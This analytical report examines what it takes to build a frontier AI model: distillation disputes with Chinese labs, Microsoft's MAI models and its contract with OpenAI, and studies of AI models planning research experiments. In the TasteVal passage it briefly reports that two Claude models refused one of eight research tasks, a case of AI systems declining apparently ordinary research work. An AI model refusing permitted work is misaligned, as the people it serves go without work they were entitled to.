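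DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly to the February accusations when TechInformed covered them. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the state-run Global Times. The newspaper's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who accuses Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the American claims groundless. The ministry described distillation as common practice and said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models.

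The ministry is right that the technique is ordinary, and Anthropic agrees. The dispute is about permission. Adapting Kimi's published weights under their licence is different from opening thousands of accounts under false names.

The evidence that the campaigns happened is fairly strong but one-sided. Anthropic says it matched account data to named researchers and senior staff, but outsiders can't inspect its logs, and it uses the findings to defend export controls in which it has a commercial interest. The agencies' advisory contains at least one mistake or loose description. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, so neither can have helped with the original R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's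 models.

The number of exchanges also helps show whether distillation is the core of these labs' work. If each answer had 2,000 tokens, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain about 300 billion tokens, or 1% of the text in Microsoft's pretraining run, which is too little to replace pretraining. But Alibaba had almost 200 times as many exchanges as the number of examples DeepSeek needed to teach its small models to reason, so they could matter a great deal in post-training. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude are a much weaker explanation for its success, although it may have taken more from other labs.

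The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. Under the same assumption, those 150,000 answers would have cost only about $12,000 at $40 per million tokens. The main expense missing from the $5.6 million is the money someone else spent building the teacher model.

### How the leading labs try to stop it

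OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers from using model outputs to develop competing models. These terms are a serious obstacle for a start-up in California, because the labs could sue it or cut off its access. They matter much less to a lab that is in a country where Anthropic doesn't sell Claude and that already gets access through resellers and false accounts.

The labs therefore rely mainly on technical defences. Anthropic usually shows users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, and it uses software to detect repetitive, coordinated requests. It has also tightened identity checks for some kinds of account and shares information about suspects with other labs and cloud companies. The American agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers, which would make the data less useful but could also give innocent customers worse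 answers.

So far these measures have not stopped the copying. When Anthropic banned one large group of Alibaba's accounts, the traffic soon moved to another group. Several labs also found ways to recover the hidden reasoning. *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic's total rose from 16 million exchanges in February to almost 200 million in September. Better detection may explain part of the increase.

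Withholding a model works better. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it doesn't offer to the general public. But a lab that keeps its best model from most customers gives up most of the income from it, and a company that has promised its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars needs that income.

### Microsoft's decision not to distil

Microsoft used to build openly on other developers' models. It distilled its small Phi models from OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5, and fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1 to make MAI-DS-R1. For the MAI base models, it adopted the rule that capabilities should be "learned, not inherited". It used no text from language models in pretraining, tried to remove AI-written pages from its web data, and began reinforcement learning with a model that had not been trained on any examples of written-out reasoning.

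As Bouchard points out in *What Did Microsoft's MAI Model Actually Train On?*, the rule still allowed Microsoft to use self-distillation and synthetic environments later in training. Microsoft trained three specialist models and distilled them into one. It also used a small Qwen model from Alibaba to find near-duplicate documents, and OpenAI's tokenizer to split text into tokens. Neither tool supplied answers for the model to imitate, and Microsoft could replace both.

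Training a model without distillation takes more time and computing power. In DeepSeek's experiment, the model that learned by itself scored 25 points lower than the distilled one, which gives some idea of how much performance a lab loses at a given size. Microsoft could afford to make up the difference with longer training, and by its own tests the resulting model was competitive with Claude Sonnet 4.6. A start-up that rents chips by the hour might not be able to afford enough training to match that result.

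Microsoft says that avoiding distillation gives it a model that is easier to steer and keeps improving through long reinforcement learning. The newsletter writer kenhuangus finds this plausible but notes that Microsoft asserts the benefit more than it measures it. A fair test would take two copies of one base model, train only one to imitate another lab's reasoning, and then put both through the same reinforcement learning. Avoiding distillation also keeps out any hidden traits that a teacher model might pass on.

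The clearer benefit of Microsoft's data pipeline is independence, since it would keep working if every rival blocked access to its models. A lab whose next model depends on a rival's answers fails the withdrawal test because the rival could cut off that supply.

Most entrants will probably fall somewhere between gathering all their own training data and relying on rivals' models. Data alone is unlikely to keep out a company that can pay for frontier computing power, since Microsoft assembled what it needed from the web, suppliers and its own experiments. Distillation is a shortcut for a smaller company, and the legal way to do it is with open-weight models whose licences allow it. The leading American labs can't prevent this by themselves. But those open-weight models are about three months behind the frontier, and the method depends on someone continuing to publish them.

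## Researchers and know-how

A company with plenty of chips and text can still use them inefficiently. Le Monde Informatique reports that, by Microsoft's own measurements, MAI-Base-2 needed 6.3 to 12.7 times less computation than MAI-Base-1 to reach the same quality. Microsoft trained both models on the same type of chip, so most of the improvement must have come from what its staff had learned. The improvement is about as large as the tenfold advantage in computing power that the leading labs have over many of the labs behind them.

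Some of this know-how is published in technical reports. The rest is tacit knowledge, which experienced people use but haven't written down. A new company has to hire people who have it or spend time and computing power acquiring it.

### Choosing experiments

A lab gets few chances at a full-size training run, so its researchers test ideas on small models and try to predict which will still help at full size. For MAI-Base-1, Microsoft AI used a "scaling ladder", a series of models of the same design that starts at 365 million active parameters. The team trained several sizes and fitted a curve to the results:

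loss = *A* × *C*⁻ᵅ + *E*

Here *C* is the computation used, *E* is the error that no amount of computation removes, and *A* and *α* are constants. To judge a change, the team works out how much computation the old design would need to reach the new model's loss. The change's efficiency gain is that amount divided by the computation the new model used.

Suppose *α* is 0.1 and a change cuts the removable part of the loss by 2%. The old design would need about 22% more computation to match it, since (1/0.98)¹⁰ ≈ 1.22, even though the improvement looks trivial on a chart. By the same arithmetic, a chance difference of 1% between two runs looks like a gain or loss of about 10% in computation. A researcher who doesn't know how much results vary by chance will keep some useless changes and throw away some good ones.

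Results from small models can also mislead. Microsoft found that its science-heavy data mixture did better at small scale but worse at large scale. Magic, a small start-up working on coding agents, reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that many changes helped tiny models but did nothing for big ones. It now tests each change on three models, the largest using about 100 times the computation of the smallest, and keeps the change only if a curve fitted to the results predicts a benefit at full size.

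The best design also depends on a lab's own software. Microsoft considered putting experts in every layer of MAI-Base-1 instead of every second layer. One version of that design was 3% more efficient, measured by the number of operations. But on Microsoft's systems, the alternating design reached the same quality in 82% of the time, so Microsoft chose it. For MAI-Base-2, its engineers raised the expert layers' use of the chips' capacity from 24% to 35%, and Microsoft then put experts in every layer. A rival that copied the earlier design would have copied a choice made to suit Microsoft's software, which the rival didn't have.

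Preparing data takes similar judgement. Standard tools for extracting text from web pages often drop the equations and code, which Microsoft most wanted, so it wrote separate extractors for some valuable sites. It also found that training on Wikipedia's raw markup worked better than training on cleaned text, which few people would guess without trying it, since the markup is about three times as long.

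### Keeping a large run stable

When Magic first tried to scale up its pretraining in late 2024, its runs "kept blowing up in a wide variety of ways". The company had to fix bugs, numerical precision problems and its rules for adjusting training settings as size increased before it could look for efficiency gains.

The loss on Microsoft's MAI-Base-1 also jumped several times early in training. According to the logs, the jumps mainly affected code and coincided with the model sending too many tokens to a few of its experts. Microsoft left the run alone, and the loss recovered quickly each time. At the rental prices used earlier for MAI-Base-2, 8,192 GPUs cost roughly $450,000 to $970,000 a day, so going back several days or continuing with a model that never recovered could have wasted millions of dollars.

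The team had already prevented a worse imbalance by changing the model's starting weights. A language model's attention layers combine information from different tokens. With random starting weights, they do little more than average the preceding tokens. This makes the tokens look alike to the model, so it sends them to the same experts. In Microsoft's example, the busiest expert received about four times the average load and at least one received nothing. Setting the attention layers' initial contribution to zero cut the busiest expert's load to 1.6 times the average.

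Microsoft also gave up some speed to make its training runs exactly repeatable. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can produce a slightly different total. GPUs working in parallel often add numbers in whatever order they arrive, but Microsoft made the order the same every time. Two runs with the same software, settings and hardware layout now produce identical models, so engineers know something is broken if the results differ unexpectedly.

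### How much a lab can publish

*Frontier Pre-training at Microsoft AI*, a blog post published on 15 October (Microsoft AI, 2026), describes the training of MAI-Base-2. Microsoft's earlier report on MAI-Base-1 was unusually detailed and included the dimensions of every model on the ladder, the learning rates and the share of each type of data. Microsoft withheld the full list of datasets and the code for the training software it wrote from scratch. It uses that code as a test text because it can be sure no other lab has trained on it.

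Microsoft borrowed much from published work. MAI-Base-1 arranges its attention layers as Google's Gemma 3 does, and it compresses data before it reaches the experts using a method Nvidia published. On four private tests, the model predicted text better than every open-weight base model Microsoft compared it with except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was ahead by less than 2% on each. By the arithmetic above, that gap could still represent a lot of computation, but published methods evidently took a well-funded team most of the way to DeepSeek's level.

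Published methods still need work before they suit a particular lab. For MAI-Base-2, Microsoft adopted Muon, an optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights after each batch of text). Its engineers had to adapt Muon in several ways to limit how much data the GPUs exchanged.

The result suggests that the best published recipes are well behind what private teams can now do. On several tests, MAI-Base-2 needed 4.2 to 12.3 times less computation than DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model to reach the same score. This is probably the comparison behind Suleyman's remark to staff about DeepSeek. Microsoft didn't use less computation overall, since Magic estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro's training took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 40% of the estimate for MAI-Base-2.

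Magic reports a larger gain over the same model. It matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model with about a fiftieth of the computation, for roughly $500,000, and then trained a better one for about $4 million. The gain came from tens of changes to the model, optimizer, training objective and data rather than a single discovery. Magic's current method is about 500 times as efficient as its method from late 2024.

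If a start-up can do this, the leading labs' know-how is not out of reach. But the comparison covers only open-weight models, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI don't release their base models, and those labs may have found many of the same improvements. Magic's advantage over DeepSeek V4 Pro and Nemotron 3 Ultra also ranged from 15 to 127 times, depending on the rival and which of the three main tests was used. After brief reinforcement learning, Magic's model solved 72% of a private set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 65% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 75% for Kimi K3 and 100% for GPT-6 Astra. The other models had probably received far more reinforcement learning, so Magic's may improve. Magic still has to turn an efficient base model into a competitive product.

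The $4 million also excludes the cost of almost two years of earlier runs and failed experiments. Another start-up could avoid much of that cost by hiring someone from Magic.

### Hiring people who have done it before

Microsoft has hired experienced people as well as training its own. In March 2026, GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers* reported that Farhadi, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, was joining Microsoft. The researchers Hanna Hajishirzi and Ranjay Krishna and Ai2's former chief operating officer, Sophie Lebrecht, were also joining. GeekWire's *Microsoft adds more former Ai2 researchers to its Superintelligence team* later counted at least ten former Ai2 staff at Microsoft, including the core of the team behind OLMo, Ai2's open-source language model. *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026)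 reports that Farhadi now leads the Superintelligence team and describes its long-term mission as self-sufficiency.

OLMo is openly published, so Microsoft could study it without hiring anyone. It presumably hired researchers who had worked on OLMo for their judgement about what to try next, and to save months of work. The hires are some evidence that openly published work doesn't replace the people who did it, although a company as rich as Microsoft might hire them for a fairly small advantage.

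The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI* describes the departures as a major loss for Ai2. Hajishirzi had been leading both OLMo and a $152 million project that involved Nvidia. A small lab can lose most of its ability to train a model when ten people leave.

The withdrawal test therefore applies to staff as well as suppliers. A lab can't make its researchers stay for five years, even if it has a five-year contract for computing power. Good records and repeatable experiments limit the damage when researchers leave, because those who remain can continue the work. Microsoft's ladder and identical reruns help with this to some extent, but they don't replace a researcher's judgment about which idea to test next.

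People who have trained models on thousands of chips are scarce partly because few employers have had that many chips. Microsoft's team gained experience by developing MAI-Base-1 through five major generations, starting with prototypes on older H100 GPUs. As more companies train large models, more people will learn how, and they can take that knowledge to other companies. xAI's rise and the reasoning models that followed OpenAI's o1 would have taken much longer if rivals had been unable to hire the leaders' researchers or rediscover what they knew.

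A leading lab such as Anthropic spends less on staff than on chips, so a company that can pay for frontier computing power can probably also afford a team of researchers. It may be harder to convince experienced researchers that the new lab will have enough chips to make joining worthwhile.

### AI models that choose experiments

A new company may soon be able to get some of this judgement by paying to use AI models. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments and learn from the results. It used eight research tasks on subjects such as selecting pretraining data, training language models and predicting human preferences. The human or model being tested described each experiment in words. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, then wrote the code, ran it on a single H100 GPU and reported the results. This kept differences in programming skill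 from affecting the comparison.

Each attempt could use up to 40 GPU-hours. The 24 human experts had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best human attempt was the baseline for the models. If the best expert needed 40 GPU-hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model's compute multiplier was 2.

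Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval: 1.15 to 4.37). The interval is wide because results differed greatly between tasks. The multiplier of the best available models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

The quality of the models' final results has improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Both trends can be real because, as in the efficiency-gain example, a slightly better result can be equivalent to a great deal of extra computation.

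AI models still lack some of what experienced researchers know. In the strongest human attempts, people first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. Researchers can also skip an experiment if they can predict its result, but models have closed only about half of the gap between a naive guess at an experiment's score and the best possible prediction.

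Frontier research is also messier than these tasks, which came with a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the scoring method had not been hidden from the experts.

None of the 540 submissions from AI models that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new component. The models mostly tuned or combined known methods, as did the experts. Of the experts' submissions, 20% tuned known methods, 72% combined them and 8% modified an existing component. Forty GPU-hours may be too little for invention, so this test can't show whether humans are better at it.

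TasteVal also gave everyone the problem to solve, whereas a lab's senior researchers have to decide which problems are worth solving. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) came closer to testing that skill by asking models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time. On this evidence, a new lab could use a rented model to plan experiments but would still want people to set its direction.

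### Renting a researcher from a competitor

Cheap AI research labour should help a new company more than the leading labs, which already have large research teams. An average TasteVal attempt cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert. A start-up with a few senior people could have the model plan hundreds of small experiments, and it would lose less if one of those people left.

But the leading labs can use models they haven't released. Suppose a lab's internal model is six months ahead of anything an entrant can rent. If the three-month doubling continues, the lab's model will use experimental computing power four times as efficiently as the rented one. The slower trend in final results implies an advantage of only about a third. The fourfold figure matters more in this market, where a lead may last only months, because TasteVal's experiments run one after another and a higher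 multiplier means reaching the same result sooner. Still, the three-month doubling is based on less than a year of data, from experiments on one GPU.

As AI makes research labour cheaper, the barrier to entry shifts from people to chips. Even if everyone used the same model, the entrant would still have fewer chips, and computing would become a larger share of research costs. At the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assumed, 40 GPU-hours cost $100, about 1% of the cost of a human expert's attempt and 35% of the cost of Opus 5.5's.

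A lab that relies on a competitor's model for research also takes on a new dependence. A start-up that used Claude to plan its pretraining could lose access mid-project because of the leading labs' terms of service. The supplier's safety rules can also limit what the model will do. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 both refused to work on one of TasteVal's eight tasks. A downloaded open-weight model would avoid the risk of a cutoff, but the start-up would be planning its experiments with a weaker model than its rivals have.

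## Microsoft's move from OpenAI's models to its own

Microsoft has far more money and computing power than most companies that want to build a frontier model. But for years it got its most capable models from OpenAI, under a contract that also limited what it could build itself. That limit ended in October 2025. Microsoft's progress since then is probably the best evidence of how quickly a company can replace a partner's models when it can afford the chips.

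### The contract until October 2025

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, with $1 billion (Ars Technica, *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, 2026). In return for this and later investments, Microsoft could use OpenAI's technology in its own products, and no other cloud company could sell access to OpenAI's models through an API. Microsoft also had a right of first refusal, meaning the first chance to supply any computing OpenAI needed.

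The contract also capped how much computation Microsoft could use to train a model of its own. Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, told Fortune (2025) that this was "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's size. Under such a cap, a developer can still double a model's active parameters if it halves the amount of training text, so Microsoft could plan fairly large models. The Information reported that Microsoft was preparing one called MAI-1 with roughly 500 billion parameters, compared with more than a trillion for GPT-4.

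Under another term, Microsoft's rights did not extend to models that reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), and OpenAI alone could decide when one had. OpenAI had publicly defined AGI as a system that can do most economically valuable cognitive tasks at least as well as a human. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early in order to end or renegotiate those rights.

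These two terms were worse for Microsoft in combination, because OpenAI could have ended Microsoft's access to its best models and Microsoft could not have prepared by training a comparable one. By the withdrawal test, Microsoft was badly exposed even though it owned the data centres. Its main protection was that OpenAI needed those data centres too.

### The agreements of October 2025 and April 2026

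Microsoft and OpenAI announced a new agreement on 28 October 2025 and amended it on 27 April 2026. The table compares the terms, as announced by OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft (2026).

| Term | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's own work | Capped training computation; no independent pursuit of AGI | Free to pursue AGI alone or with others; a much higher limit if it uses OpenAI's technology to do so | No change announced |
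| Licence to OpenAI's models and products | Exclusive, and only until AGI | To 2032, including models after AGI; exclusive until AGI | To 2032, but not exclusive |
| Who decides that AGI has arrived | OpenAI | OpenAI, subject to an independent expert panel | Not mentioned |
| Where OpenAI can sell API access | Microsoft's Azure cloud | Azure, except to US national security customers | Any cloud, usually with Azure first |
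| OpenAI's computing | Microsoft has first refusal | No first refusal; OpenAI commits to another $250 billion of Azure services | Microsoft remains the primary cloud partner |
| Revenue OpenAI shares with Microsoft | Until AGI | Until the panel verifies AGI | Until 2030, up to a total cap |

The October agreement also gave Microsoft about 27% of OpenAI's new for-profit company, a stake worth roughly $135 billion. The whole company was valued at about $500 billion.

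Microsoft used its new freedom nine days later, when Suleyman announced the MAI Superintelligence Team. The team aims to build "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that always serves people. Fortune pointed out that no superintelligent system exists and called the term better marketing than science.

Under the October agreement, Microsoft keeps its rights to the design and weights of OpenAI's models, and to the code for running and fine-tuning them. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, and to models meant only for internal use, end in 2030 or when the panel verifies AGI, whichever comes first. After that, Microsoft could still run and adapt an OpenAI model, but would no longer have a right to learn how OpenAI makes the next one.

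The remaining limit on computation seems unlikely to matter soon. It applies only if Microsoft uses OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before anyone has declared it. OpenAI also described the thresholds as significantly larger than the systems used to train leading models in October 2025. If the thresholds exceed the computation that xAI used for Grok 4, MAI-Base-2 used less than 5% of what the contract allows. At the fivefold annual growth typical of frontier training, Microsoft would take almost two years to go from MAI-Base-2's level to Grok 4's.

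The April amendment followed a deal between OpenAI and Amazon. OpenAI planned to buy two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips, and Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, according to the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026). Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but took no legal action. Instead, it gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models. In exchange, it stopped paying OpenAI a share of what it earns from reselling them, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). OpenAI still pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, up to the cap.

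Microsoft also gained some certainty, because OpenAI's payments now continue to 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Directions on Microsoft interprets this as the end of the AGI clause. The phrase refers only to the payments, but the licence also has a fixed end date. The April announcement doesn't mention the research rights or the computation thresholds, so both may still apply.

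OpenAI soon used the amendment to launch *GPT-6 Astra* through Amazon's cloud as well as Azure. A company that wants OpenAI's models no longer has to become a Microsoft customer, which gives Microsoft another reason to have models that only it can sell.

### MAI-1-preview and MAI-Thinking-1

Microsoft released MAI-1-preview in August 2025, while the old contract was still in force. Dataconomy (2025) reports that it ranked 13th for text on LMArena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, behind models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Suleyman told Semafor that the model was "punching way above its weight". Microsoft had trained it on about 15,000 H100 GPUs, while xAI used more than 100,000 for Grok, according to Semafor's *Microsoft unveils powerful new homegrown AI models*.

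MAI-1-preview had fallen to 24th place by the time of a staff meeting described in Business Insider's *Microsoft to spend heavily to build its own AI chip cluster*. At the meeting, Suleyman said Microsoft aimed to become self-sufficient in AI and needed larger clusters, but would keep using other developers' models where that made sense.

MAI-Thinking-1 followed on 2 June 2026, seven months after the new agreement. It was Microsoft's first reasoning model, built on MAI-Base-1, with 35 billion active parameters out of about a trillion. Microsoft AI reported these results:

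| Test | What it covers | MAI-Thinking-1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 97.0% |
| AIME 2026 | Competition mathematics | 94.5% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Short programming problems | 87.7% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software projects | 52.8% |

The mathematics scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish between strong models. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so a score of 97% means missing fewer than one on average. SWE-Bench Pro left much more room for improvement.

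Microsoft called the model competitive with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a wide range of tests. The Decoder's *Build 2026* (2026) placed it roughly level with DeepSeek V3.2, and its headline described Microsoft as "playing catch-up on reasoning". Cursor had already tried DeepSeek V3.2 as a possible base for a product it launched in March. So by June Microsoft had improved a lot on 24th place but was still behind the frontier, having about matched an open-weight model that was at least a few months old.

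Microsoft presented the process that produced the model as a greater achievement than the model itself. It calls the combination of data pipeline, training software, practice tasks and tests a "hill-climbing machine", and intends to use it to make each successive model better. During reinforcement learning, performance improved roughly log-linearly over thousands of steps. Each doubling of the training added about the same number of points, so the gains continued but each one required more training than the last.

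In *Building a hill-climbing machine* (2026), Suleyman forecasts that the leading AI companies' training computation will increase another thousandfold over three years. That would be tenfold a year, twice the rate Epoch AI has measured since 2020.

### Replacing OpenAI in Microsoft's own products

Microsoft doesn't need a frontier model for everything it sells. Microsoft AI's *Hill-climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* describes using reinforcement learning in an Excel environment, where the model works on a spreadsheet and a grader scores the result.

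Microsoft says user feedback shows that its own model matches OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on the most common Excel tasks. Those tasks are probably the easiest to match, and users may not notice small differences when they ask for a chart or a formula. The feedback is therefore good evidence that Microsoft can replace OpenAI for routine spreadsheet work, but only weak evidence about harder tasks.

The Excel model is also small enough to run on H100 GPUs and even on older A100s, so Microsoft can keep more of its newest chips for training or for larger models. A start-up could copy the training method, but it would have a harder time getting the same feedback without Excel's users.

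Microsoft has also replaced models that do narrower jobs. In *Optimizing the frontier*, Microsoft AI reports that its own voice model now runs in the company's call-centre software and has cut GPU costs there by up to 89%. Its transcription model works in 58 languages in a product that 170,000 medical providers use. Microsoft gives resilience as a second reason for the change and advises businesses to assume that any model they rely on could disappear.

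### MAI-Base-2 on OpenAI's test

Microsoft announced MAI-Base-2 on 15 October 2026. Five weeks later, OpenAI published its log-perplexity scores on its internal source code. Suleyman replied the same day with scores for Microsoft's base models on the same text, which OpenAI had given Microsoft permission to use. *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (Faisal, 2026) quotes his post at length. MAI-Base-2 scored 0.819, which Suleyman described as "in the same ballpark" as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

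The table sets Microsoft's scores beside the values that KIberblick gives for OpenAI.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| MAI-Base-1 | 0.878 | 42% |
| MAI-Base-2 | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI's newest models | below 0.8 | 45% or more |
| One more recent OpenAI model | about 0.76 | 47% |

These figures are easier to compare than most scores from different labs because the MAI models use OpenAI's tokenizer, which splits the text into the same tokens. GPT-4 is the exception because it used an older tokenizer. Suleyman suggested that labs with different tokenizers report bits per byte instead. That measure divides the total error by the text's length in bytes, which is the same for every tokenizer.

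MAI-Base-2 improved on its predecessor's score by 0.059. Microsoft would need to improve it by another 0.059 to match the OpenAI model that scored 0.76 and began to solve long-open mathematics problems.

For the first of those steps, Microsoft made MAI-Base-2's training run about 3.8 times as large as MAI-Base-1's main run, and it says its new methods need 6.3 to 12.7 times less computation for the same quality. Together, these changes were equivalent to training MAI-Base-1 with roughly 24 to 48 times as much computation. Another step of the same size would probably need at least as large an increase, because added computation reduces a model's loss more slowly as the model gets better.

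If a lab's computation grew fivefold each year and its methods improved threefold, its combined gain would be 15-fold a year, and a step of that size would take a little over a year. Microsoft took less time for its last step. It published its report on MAI-Base-1 in June and finished pretraining MAI-Base-2 by mid-October, though it must have finished MAI-Base-1 some time before the report, so the gap between the models was longer than those dates suggest. A young lab also has more easy improvements to find than a mature one.

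Microsoft had come close to matching one of OpenAI's base models, but OpenAI had already replaced that model. By late November, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, and its pretraining was still improving rapidly.

That base model was older than the name GPT-5.6 suggests. The private comparison Suleyman described to staff in October was with a model codenamed "Spud", which he said powered GPT-5.6. The newsletter Natural 20 (2026) gives "Spud" as the codename of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released on 23 April. If GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 used the same base, Microsoft finished its own base model almost six months after OpenAI started selling the equivalent one. Microsoft still had to post-train its model, so the gap between finished products was probably longer.

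### A quarter of OpenAI's computation

Suleyman went further at that October staff meeting, saying that MAI-Base-2 was better than the model behind GPT-5.6 Sol and that Microsoft had trained it with a quarter of the computation OpenAI used. 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：新基础模型超越OpenAI同类产品，算力仅为其四分之一* (2026) relays the remarks from Business Insider.

The claim is based on technical information Microsoft has about OpenAI's models and on tests Microsoft ran privately. The tests measured how well each model predicts data, which is similar to what log-perplexity measures. Outsiders can't check the test results or the figure for OpenAI's computation. Microsoft declined to comment on the report, and OpenAI didn't respond.

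The figure is at least plausible. If MAI-Base-2 took 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, OpenAI's model would have taken about 10²⁶ FLOP, a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4.

By November, the description of Microsoft's model had changed from "better" to "in the same ballpark". Both could be true, since Microsoft's private tests may cover subjects on which its model does well, while OpenAI's text is all code. But if MAI-Base-2 had done clearly better on OpenAI's text, Suleyman would presumably have said so. It is safer to assume that the two base models are about equally good.

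Even so, matching OpenAI's model with a quarter of the computation would be impressive, though some of the saving would come simply from training later. Suppose the computation needed for a given quality falls threefold each year. A lab that trains six months after its rival then needs about 1.7 times less, and one that trains a year later needs three times less. Microsoft's own skill would then account for the remaining factor of 1.3 to 2.3.

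Microsoft may also have learned from OpenAI, because it had a contractual right to OpenAI's confidential research methods while it was developing MAI-Base-2. There is no sign that it used them, and its publications about MAI-Base-1 show that it did a great deal of work itself. But even knowing which approaches had failed at OpenAI could have saved Microsoft many experiments. A new company without such a contract should be cautious about taking the figure of a quarter as its target.

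Suleyman has mixed incentives. His division has to justify its budget, which gives him a reason to present the result as favorably as possible. But Microsoft owns a stake in OpenAI worth perhaps more than $100 billion, and that stake could lose value if investors start to believe that others can match OpenAI's models cheaply.

### From a good base model to a good product

Two companies with equally good base models can have very different products. The clearest example is OpenAI's long run of post-training improvements from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, and Ivanov found a similar effect in open-weight models. KIberblick notes that written-out reasoning makes a model much more capable without lowering its log-perplexity. It also cites a January preprint in which Google DeepMind researchers showed that lower perplexity doesn't always mean a better model.

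Microsoft's own record also suggests that it is further behind in post-training than in pretraining. MAI-Base-1 scored better than GPT-4, and if OpenAI's score barely changed before GPT-5.3, MAI-Base-1 probably scored about as well as the base of GPT-5.2. But the reasoning model Microsoft built from it was still catching up with other developers' models in June 2026.

The next products came on 17 November, when Microsoft released seven models. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) compares three of them with recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic:

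| Microsoft's model | Compared with | Quality | Price or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI Code 2 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 98% | about 40% |
| MAI Code 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 96% | 5% |
| MAI Code 2 Flash | GPT-6 Luna | about equal | 65% |
| MAI Cyber 2 Flash | GPT-6 Astra | higher, on one cybersecurity test | under 2% per task |

If the first two rows use the same measure of quality and price, they imply that Opus 5.5 is about 2% better than GPT-6.1 Sol and costs eight times as much. Many buyers would choose the cheaper model. But a test on which such different models score almost the same may be too easy to show what the extra money buys. Buyers with long or unusual tasks care most about quality, and a percentage of another model's average score is a poor guide to how well a model handles those tasks.

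Microsoft compared its main coding model with GPT-6.1 Sol, although OpenAI released the stronger GPT-6.2 Astra that same month. Microsoft was selling these models mainly on price. Its site describes the coding model as fast and lightweight. In mid-November, the general reasoning model listed there was still MAI-Thinking-1, which was built on the older base.

Microsoft has shown that it can make cheap models that are good at particular tasks. It has yet to release a general model that competes with the best from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. MAI-Base-2 might make that possible, but no one can judge this until Microsoft releases a general reasoning model built on it.

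### If OpenAI withdrew

If OpenAI stopped working with Microsoft tomorrow but kept supplying everyone else, Microsoft could keep training its own models. It has the data, training software, researchers and data centres, and it made the MAI base models without training on text from OpenAI's models.

The tokenizer Microsoft shares with OpenAI would not be an obstacle. Microsoft AI saw some improvement with tokenizers it trained itself, but chose OpenAI's because it fitted the company's existing tools. Microsoft would probably keep using OpenAI's tokenizer in current models, because their weights depend on its vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens. It could switch when it trained the next base model.

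Losing access to OpenAI's internal information would hurt Microsoft more. Microsoft can currently compare its own unfinished model with OpenAI's and find out how much computation OpenAI used. Without that information, it would have to judge its progress against released products, as other entrants do. It would take longer to notice if it was falling behind, but it could still train its next model.

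The larger loss would be in Microsoft's products. The company still uses OpenAI's models in its Copilot assistants and sells access to the models to Azure customers. Microsoft's own models could take over common spreadsheet tasks, transcription and a good deal of programming. For the hardest work, Microsoft would need to buy from another lab or accept worse results. Azure customers who wanted OpenAI's newest models could move to Amazon.

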